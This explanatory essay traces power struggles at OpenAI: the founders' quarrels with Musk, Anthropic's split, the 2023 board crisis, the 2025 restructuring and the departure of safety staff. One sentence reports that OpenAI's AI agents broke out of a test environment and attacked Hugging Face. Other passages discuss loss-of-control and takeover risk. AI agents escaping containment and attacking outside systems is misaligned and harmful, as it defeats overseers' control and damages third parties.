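Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's proposal, and on 19 September they were considering a final commitment. The next day they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They still wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable". But they had realised that his proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They feared that, whatever he intended now, he would choose to keep his control as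 the company got closer to AGI.

They reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They shared that fear, and thought it foolish to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when they could design one that prevented that.

They also said they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the talks. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Yet they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue. They called him a genuine counterbalance to Musk and admitted that they were much worse at playing that part. Musk's departure would therefore leave Altman with no comparable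 counterweight. Six years after the talks, Sutskever helped to dismiss Altman.

The two men admitted that they had kept quiet for so long because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing their partners. They had also been guided by the prospect of a financial return in two or three years, and had assumed that control was unimportant if their equity was good. This roughly fits selectorate theory, in which supporters accept private rewards and leave command to the leader. Thinking seriously about what would happen if the company succeeded changed their minds. This is some evidence that people stop treating shares as a substitute for control once they believe that AGI is coming, but it concerns only two people, and OpenAI had an interest in publishing their high-minded reasons.

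### Each side tried to stop the other from leaving

Musk replied the same afternoon that he had had enough. Sutskever and Brockman could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". He seems to have been less worried about losing a vote than about paying for a laboratory whose best people would then leave. OpenAI said in an earlier post that he withheld money during the negotiations and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

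In early October Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise from Sutskever and Brockman not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement, which normally stops people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever and Brockman never agreed, partly because Musk himself would have remained free to start a competitor, leaving them stuck in an organisation that could not raise enough money while he built AGI at Tesla, his car company.

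The same post prints private notes Brockman made that November. One list ranks a for-profit company with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and "us quitting and doing our own thing" third. Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", but he was unsure that things would end well if Musk started a competitor. He noted that they had a strong position, but "it can of course all go away very quickly". Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". They privately considered removing Musk and decided against it, in part because Sutskever thought it would be wrong.

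Musk then tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. On 31 January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned the next month, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% unless it changed drastically. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. The founders had avoided giving one donor control, but they had come to depend on Microsoft for both money and computing power.

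### The departure that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who was also a senior manager there. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, describe Anthropic as a rival formed by seven former OpenAI leaders. No lawsuit has forced these founders to hand over their emails, so the evidence about their motives comes mostly from what they and OpenAI chose to say.

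OpenAI's friendly announcement at the time said that the departing group planned a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Others have attributed the split to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, or to a dislike of selling AI at all. Dario Amodei rejected both explanations in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He pointed out that he had helped to build GPT-3, the first language model that OpenAI sold, and had been involved in selling it. He cared about how a company did such things, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

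These accounts overlap more than they conflict. A person can accept a Microsoft deal in principle and still object to its terms or to the people negotiating it. Anthropic went on to sell AI products and take money from large technology companies, so its founders probably did not object to commerce itself. Their later conduct fits better with a dispute over who should make the decisions. Amodei's version deserves some caution because it is also the one that best suits him as head of a company that now does much of what OpenAI does.

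A dissatisfied minority that can leave does not have to win an internal argument or find out secretly whether everyone else agrees with it. The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic would probably have been too few for the kind of rebellion that Boix and Svolik model, but they were enough to start another lab, which announced $124 million of investment in May 2021.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a business and enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation if Musk had won, and he also wanted the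 court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had treated the nonprofit as a shell, moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit arm. They cited notes in which Brockman wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that a promise to remain a nonprofit would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. OpenAI replied that these passages explained why Brockman and Sutskever had refused to make that promise. Its lawyers said that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, that he had supported a for-profit company as long as he could run it, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor. Brockman testified that Musk had stormed out of a meeting in 2017 when the others refused him absolute control, according to TechCentral.ie's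 *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury ruled only on timing and did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, so the verdict does not support either side's account of the original bargain.

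Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). ARY News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the judge suggested he might struggle on appeal because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Appeal courts are generally reluctant to overturn a jury on the facts.

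The suit shows that a founder who had left eight years earlier could still ask a court to remove the head of a leading AI company, a remedy no dictator's former ally has had. But more than two years passed between Musk's first filing and the verdict, and the court still did not decide the main question. If a court took that long to settle a dispute over a winning project, the person it ordered out of office might well be able to refuse by then.

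### Why leaving was possible

Both splits depended on the people who left being able to compete with OpenAI. Much of what they needed was knowledge they already had, and they could find money and hardware elsewhere. OpenAI's lead was not so large that competing with it was hopeless. California also generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

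Trade-secret law limits what people who leave a lab can take with them, though a company may find it hard to hold a rival responsible. xAI sued OpenAI in a separate case over Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal secrets, as reported in South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

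The link between the 2017 quarrel and xAI is uncertain, because Musk founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI, when ChatGPT had already given rich technologists a reason to start AI companies. Anthropic is a clearer case of a dispute at OpenAI producing a rival lab. The founders of both companies were also unusual, since Musk could pay for a lab himself and Anthropic's founders had led some of the most important work in the field. Ordinary engineers who disagreed with the leadership could change jobs but lacked the means to create a rival.

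Still, these disputes were less dangerous than they might have been because people could leave. Nobody had to seize the weights or lock anyone out of the office. Brockman and his colleagues could tolerate an impasse partly because Musk might end it by leaving. But everyone else was worse off, because each departure eventually added another competitor to a race that many of the founders already considered too fast.

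### Whether anyone could leave a winning project

During the negotiations, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, and wrote that once OpenAI was on track to AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual". If they were right, a threat to resign would lose its force at about the time the founders would most want to use it.

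The first obstacle for a new lab would be time. Anthropic released its first public chatbot in March 2023, about two years after it was founded, which was a quick start by a very strong team. A new lab would have nothing to show within a window of a few months. Meanwhile, at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the leader would make what used to be four years of progress in two. The new lab would have to catch up without the AI that made the leader so fast.

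A newcomer would also find it harder to raise money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, which would take about $12 million of equipment. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling OpenAI it needed "billions per year immediately". Investors pay such sums because they hope to own part of a winner, so they would have little reason to back a newcomer against a project that nobody could resist, particularly if that project could disable the newcomer's chips, as it could on Altman's single-firm path.

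The further ahead a project is, the more its secrets are worth to its rivals, so a researcher who wanted to leave could be extremely valuable to the second-placed lab. Leaving to found a start-up is an ordinary career move today, but to the commander of a leading project it would look like a threat to the whole lead. Leaving might remain physically possible, but it would be closer to defecting from a country at war, and the commander would have strong reason to prevent it with tighter secrecy, surveillance or, in a state programme, arrest.

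Suppose a group would gain 100 from running a successful lab of its own, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of succeeding if it leaves. To keep the group, the leader has to offer it a place worth at least 20. If the chance falls to one in a hundred, an offer worth 1 is enough, unless the group has some other way to cause trouble, such as holding credentials that nobody else has.

People without an exit may submit, as many officials under dictators have done. They may also fight harder, because they couldn't start again elsewhere with a few hundred million dollars if they lost. The two OpenAI splits can't show which is more likely, since everyone involved had somewhere to go, but they do suggest that timing matters. Sutskever and Brockman raised their objections just before they would have committed themselves, when they could still manage without Musk. If they had waited until OpenAI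 was far ahead and Musk held four of the seven board seats, he could have ignored the same email.

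## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. No other dispute at an AI company shows as clearly that legal authority can achieve little when other people control what the company needs to operate.

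A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its directors did not answer to shareholders. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, including Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements. The departures had reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four, and exactly four directors opposed Altman.

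### The five days

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and told him on a video call at about midday. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law journal article by Fan and Nguyen (2025), describes what followed. The four directors removed Brockman, who had not been in the meeting, as chairman. They hoped to keep him as president, but he resigned the same day. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only member of management who had known in advance. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had about one minute's notice, according to *Five Days*, an anonymous online timeline.

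The board said in its public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision came from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. By then investors and employees were pressing the directors to take Altman back, and news outlets reported that the directors were considering it.

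The talks failed on Sunday. According to press reports, Murati was by then trying to bring Altman back herself. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI lab inside Microsoft. The same day OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and reinstated the two men. They also demanded two new independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board that summer. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI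 employees.

Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, or around 95%. Tech Brew (2023) reported that the same share of roughly 770 employees, or about 730 people, had signed by Monday evening. Murati, Lightcap and Sutskever signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said on Tuesday that the company would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined. At about ten that night OpenAI announced a settlement. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would have a seat on the board. The new board would be Taylor, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of Altman's four opponents to keep his seat. Altman agreed to an investigation into what had happened, and rejoined the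 board in March 2024 after it ended.

### The directors' evidence

Much of what the directors knew came out two years later, when lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Sutskever under oath for nearly ten hours. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post on the transcript, describes a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

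Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and the departures of 2023 met that condition. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The directors conferred in secret, like the rebels in Boix and Svolik's model, even though they were entitled to discuss Altman's performance.

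The secrecy weakened the evidence. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He said he had believed her and had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. The directors were relying heavily on one executive who still had to work with Altman's supporters.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, based on interviews with insiders. According to Hagey, the board came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. In the winter of 2022, by her account, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, the company's most advanced model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reports that the directors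 expected Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead, she joined the executives demanding an explanation, and the directors felt they could not fully explain without exposing her as a source.

Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman defended his honesty at the trial. The verdict did not settle whose account was right.

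Sutskever also said that over the weekend the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. He could not say which side had approached the other first. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. If they had succeeded, a group that had left OpenAI three years earlier would have gained command of it by agreement with four directors, and OpenAI's staff would have had no say. It seems unlikely that employees who were already threatening to leave for Microsoft would have stayed to work for their closest competitor. The talks also suggest that the directors had not settled on a new leader when they dismissed the chief executive.

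The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that people still dispute the reasons for the dismissal.

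The review counts against the way many people remember the crisis, as safety advocates trying to stop a reckless company. But concern about safety and loss of trust in the chief executive are not entirely separate explanations. Part-time directors learn about an AI system mostly from the people who run the company. If they think the chief executive has misled them about a safety approval, they lose both their trust in him and their means of judging whether the product is safe.

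### Why legal authority failed

The directors had the right to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but Altman's supporters had or could obtain nearly every other means of controlling OpenAI.

The staff mattered most because they trained the models and kept them running, and few people elsewhere could have replaced them. An engineer who resigned alone in protest would have risked a career and a large amount of unvested stock. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. The letter removed much of the rest, and once several hundred colleagues had signed it, refusing probably took more courage than signing. Unlike rebels against a dictator, OpenAI's employees could see from the signatures how many others had joined them.

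Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time. If the company fell apart, there would be no sale. Many employees also admired Altman and were angry at how the directors had treated him, so the planned sale doesn't prove that they signed for the money. But both loyalty and self-interest gave them reason to back Altman, and the directors had nothing to offer them for siding with the board.

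Microsoft's cloud ran OpenAI's research and products, and Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that week that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to carry on. He was exaggerating about the people, since OpenAI's staff had not moved to Microsoft, but the company was close to having everything it needed to continue OpenAI's work outside the board's control.

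Investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but they could refuse it more money, and a company spending billions to train its models could not last long without any. Reports at the time said that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised in January 2023, and that much of the sum was to come as cloud computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls groups with this kind of power "superstakeholders". They include employees paid in equity and suppliers who are also investors, and they all gain when the company's profits rise. OpenAI had protected its mission from ordinary shareholders but left it exposed to these more powerful groups. The chapter predicts that the same pressure will wear down the missions of other AI companies, a process it calls amoral drift.

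A public explanation was the only leverage the directors had but did not use. Their statement amounted to an accusation of dishonesty without evidence. Lightcap's memo then ruled out the reasons that might have won them some sympathy. Employees deciding whether to sign the letter had to choose between a leader who had made the company a success and four directors who would not say what he had done wrong.

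### Powerless or badly prepared

The superstakeholder argument implies that the board could not have succeeded, since it would apply to any board that acted against the wishes of both the staff and Microsoft. On this reading, the nonprofit kept control only as long as nobody had reason to resist it.

The other reading is that the directors were at fault. They gave their largest partner a minute's notice, had no permanent successor and relied on an interim chief who turned against them. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. He had also misjudged the employees he worked with every day, expecting them not to feel strongly either way.

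The board made some of these mistakes because its position was weak. To prepare properly, the directors would have had to sound out executives, Microsoft and possible successors, any of whom might have told Altman. He would then have had days or weeks to rally the supporters he in fact rallied over a weekend. The directors acted without warning because they were afraid of losing an open contest, but doing so lost them the support they needed to win.

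The directors could more safely have suspended Altman while an outside firm investigated, and published two or three specific examples such as the safety approvals. Employees would have found it harder to demand an end to an investigation than the reversal of an unexplained dismissal. Microsoft might also have waited for the result. The directors might still have lost, because a suspended chief executive can also go to Microsoft, but their chances would surely have been better.

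The old directors' legal authority gave them some leverage in the negotiations, because an orderly handover required their agreement. Altman had to give up his board seat for a few months and accept an investigation, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

The directors could also have refused to settle. Executives warned them that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and Sutskever testified that Toner said this could be consistent with the company's mission. Her position, which shocked many people, follows from the charter of a nonprofit set up to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. But destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any authority over them. The directors' threat to let OpenAI collapse would have been stronger if the staff had had nowhere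 else to go.

### Do mission guardians defeat themselves?

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral student Idan Reiter draw a harsher lesson in a 2026 paper, which Gioino reported on for Fortune. They argue that "mission guardians", directors who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose, may cost investors a great deal and also bring about the outcome the directors were trying to prevent.

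They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there. It later spun off its ice cream business.

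Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought they could not rely on Altman to run a safe company. He is still there, but the directors who cared about safety and leading researchers who shared their concerns have left. Fried concludes that an attempt to make OpenAI safer has probably made it less safe.

The argument relies on very few cases. Gioino notes that only three companies have had guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, has yet to face a serious test. The OpenAI case is also a poor fit if WilmerHale was right that safety did not prompt the dismissal. And some of the researchers might have left whatever the board did, since the later disputes over safety had separate causes.

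*Amoral Drift* diagnoses the same events differently. If employees and suppliers defeated the board, then the guardians were too weak, and giving investors more power over them would make the problem worse. Fried prefers to let a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians, because the guardians will then back down before a conflict escalates. That would suit an ordinary consumer business, such as an ice cream company, but in a winning project the guardians would be most likely to back down when the potential gain was largest, which is when outsiders would most want them to stand firm.

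Fried and Reiter are more persuasive about failed attempts to remove a leader than about guardians in general. A board that tries and fails will probably lose its seats, and everyone sees that the leader can survive. Altman was more secure in December 2023 than in October, as Svolik's dictators are after a failed rebellion.

### The rules since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised itself on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors.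 The Foundation also has the right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the combined value of the Foundation's stake and this right at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

A special class of shares, held only by the Foundation, gives it sole power to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them at any time. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, points out that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

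If every share carries one vote, removing directors without the Foundation's consent would be hard, based on the stakes at closing. The other shareholders held 74%, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have to vote for removal. Without Microsoft, they would have only 47%, too little to remove anyone. The Foundation would also choose the replacements for any directors removed, so shareholders could remove a few directors but could not easily take over the board. New investment since closing will have changed the percentages.

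The nonprofit has a more specific power over safety than it had in 2023. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on matters of safety and security. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any reduction in its special rights.

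The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the 2026 trial that it had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had pushed back. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony answers part of this criticism. The nonprofit had also tried to impose its values in November 2023, if trust in the chief executive counts as one of them. But two delays that nobody resisted are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee tried to stop a product on which the company's future depended.

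The committee also has limited means of learning what happens inside the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that it has its own staff to oversee the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's published safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision.

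### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the restructuring. Those nine would largely be supervising themselves. The page also lists business interests that could affect their judgement. For example, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

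D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still on the board, while Taylor and Summers joined through a settlement that the old directors had to accept. Fried's statement to Fortune that Altman had chosen the directors himself therefore goes a bit too far, as does the description of them as largely deferring to him in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Even so, nobody with a record of deferring to Altman's critics has much influence over who joins next, and directors who had just watched their predecessors lose had good reason to be cautious.

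Only two directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve the Foundation alone. The attorneys general required at least two within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's AI alignment research until 2021 and is a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI. He sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

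Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He said he was joining to help reduce it, and that he meant neither to endorse nor to criticise OpenAI's practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that in November 2026 Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down.

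Companies rarely have a director who says in public that they should stop a central part of their work. OpenAI did not have to choose someone so outspoken, and the appointment gives the safety committee far more technical knowledge. But he has one vote out of eleven on the Foundation's board and none on the company's. To stop the research, he would have to persuade his colleagues or use publicity, which the directors of 2023 barely tried.

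### Microsoft and the end of the AGI clause

The old structure also gave the nonprofit possible leverage over Microsoft, its most powerful partner. From 2019, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached that point. In principle, the board could therefore have denied Microsoft commercial rights to AGI and anything developed after it.

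The clause depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies changed the test. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI's systems clearly could not do that in November 2023, so the clause gave the directors no leverage over Microsoft when they needed it.

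From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A declaration would also matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030.

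Microsoft (2026) announced new terms on 27 April. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reported that the clause had been removed. The announcement does not mention the panel or the confidential research methods, so a declaration that OpenAI has built AGI might still have some effect on those. For models and products, it no longer seems to matter who makes that declaration.

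Before the restructuring, OpenAI said that AGI was explicitly reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation no longer has that right, beyond its authority over safety and its power over directors. If OpenAI became the winning project before 2033, Microsoft could hold a valid licence to its AI. That might make Microsoft a rival for command, or at least an outsider OpenAI would have to keep happy, for as long as courts could enforce the licence.

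Microsoft has less leverage over OpenAI than it had in 2023. OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud company. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips, and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. No single supplier could now take in rebelling staff and provide most of their computing power as easily as Microsoft could have in 2023. But OpenAI now has more large investors who would be alarmed by a fight over its leadership.

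### Whether the same board could win today

| | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a majority of the nonprofit's board | 4 of 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Directors who also sit on the company's board | No separate company board | 9 of 11 |
| Power to halt a release | Part of general control | Written into an agreement with California |
| Main source of computing power | Microsoft | Microsoft, with others allowed |

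A board that tried to dismiss Altman without warning would probably lose again. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted to dismiss him, they would need four of the eight other directors, not counting Altman, assuming a simple majority decides. Employees would still own shares whose value depended on the company staying together. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, as it reportedly plans to, they could see from the share price how much the dispute was costing them. Well-funded competitors would be glad to hire anyone who wanted to leave.

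A better-prepared board with a strong case would have some advantages that the 2023 directors lacked. The attorneys general now have written commitments from OpenAI and regular meetings with its leaders, so the directors could bring them evidence before acting. If Altman's supporters tried to rewrite the rules afterwards, the attorneys general could go to court. That might take months, but it would give employees and investors a reason to hesitate. OpenAI also has many more staff than in 2023, and they might be slower to unite behind one letter.

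The safety committee has a better chance of winning a narrower dispute, such as one over delaying a model by a few weeks. A delay like that doesn't threaten anyone's job, and the directors would not need to find a new leader or persuade the whole staff to accept one. They would need only enough cooperation to keep the model from going on sale, and they now have explicit authority to demand it.

The power to block a release would not stop a chief executive from using superintelligence to take power, since he could run it inside the company. The committee oversees development as well as release and can require measures to reduce a risk, so it might be able to order the company to stop using a model internally. That may depend on an unpublished OpenAI document from September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers.

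## Safety staff against management, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped decide who ran the company, but they were backing the chief executive. Employees who have opposed management since then have had a harder time. Most of them worked on safety, and there were never enough of them to stop the company from operating.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Managers had no schedule to keep to, so they could always say that the hardware would come later. The promise also covered a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total capacity grew fivefold, the team's share would fall from 20% to 4%.

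OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Press reports at the time said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20% it had promised.

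Fortune (2024) named three others who had already left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had left earlier that year, and the company had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what information either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told an interviewer that he had sent a document about safety to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI's staff had a very similar argument two years later.

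Fortune reported in October 2024 that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had joined Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

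Losing half of its safety staff embarrassed OpenAI, but it kept releasing products. The employees who backed Altman in 2023 had more leverage, because they had threatened to quit in numbers that would have left nobody able to run the company. A team studying how to control future systems can quit without delaying the current one, and a manager who thinks safety work slows the company down may even expect to move faster without them. Departures also leave fewer employees to object to later decisions.

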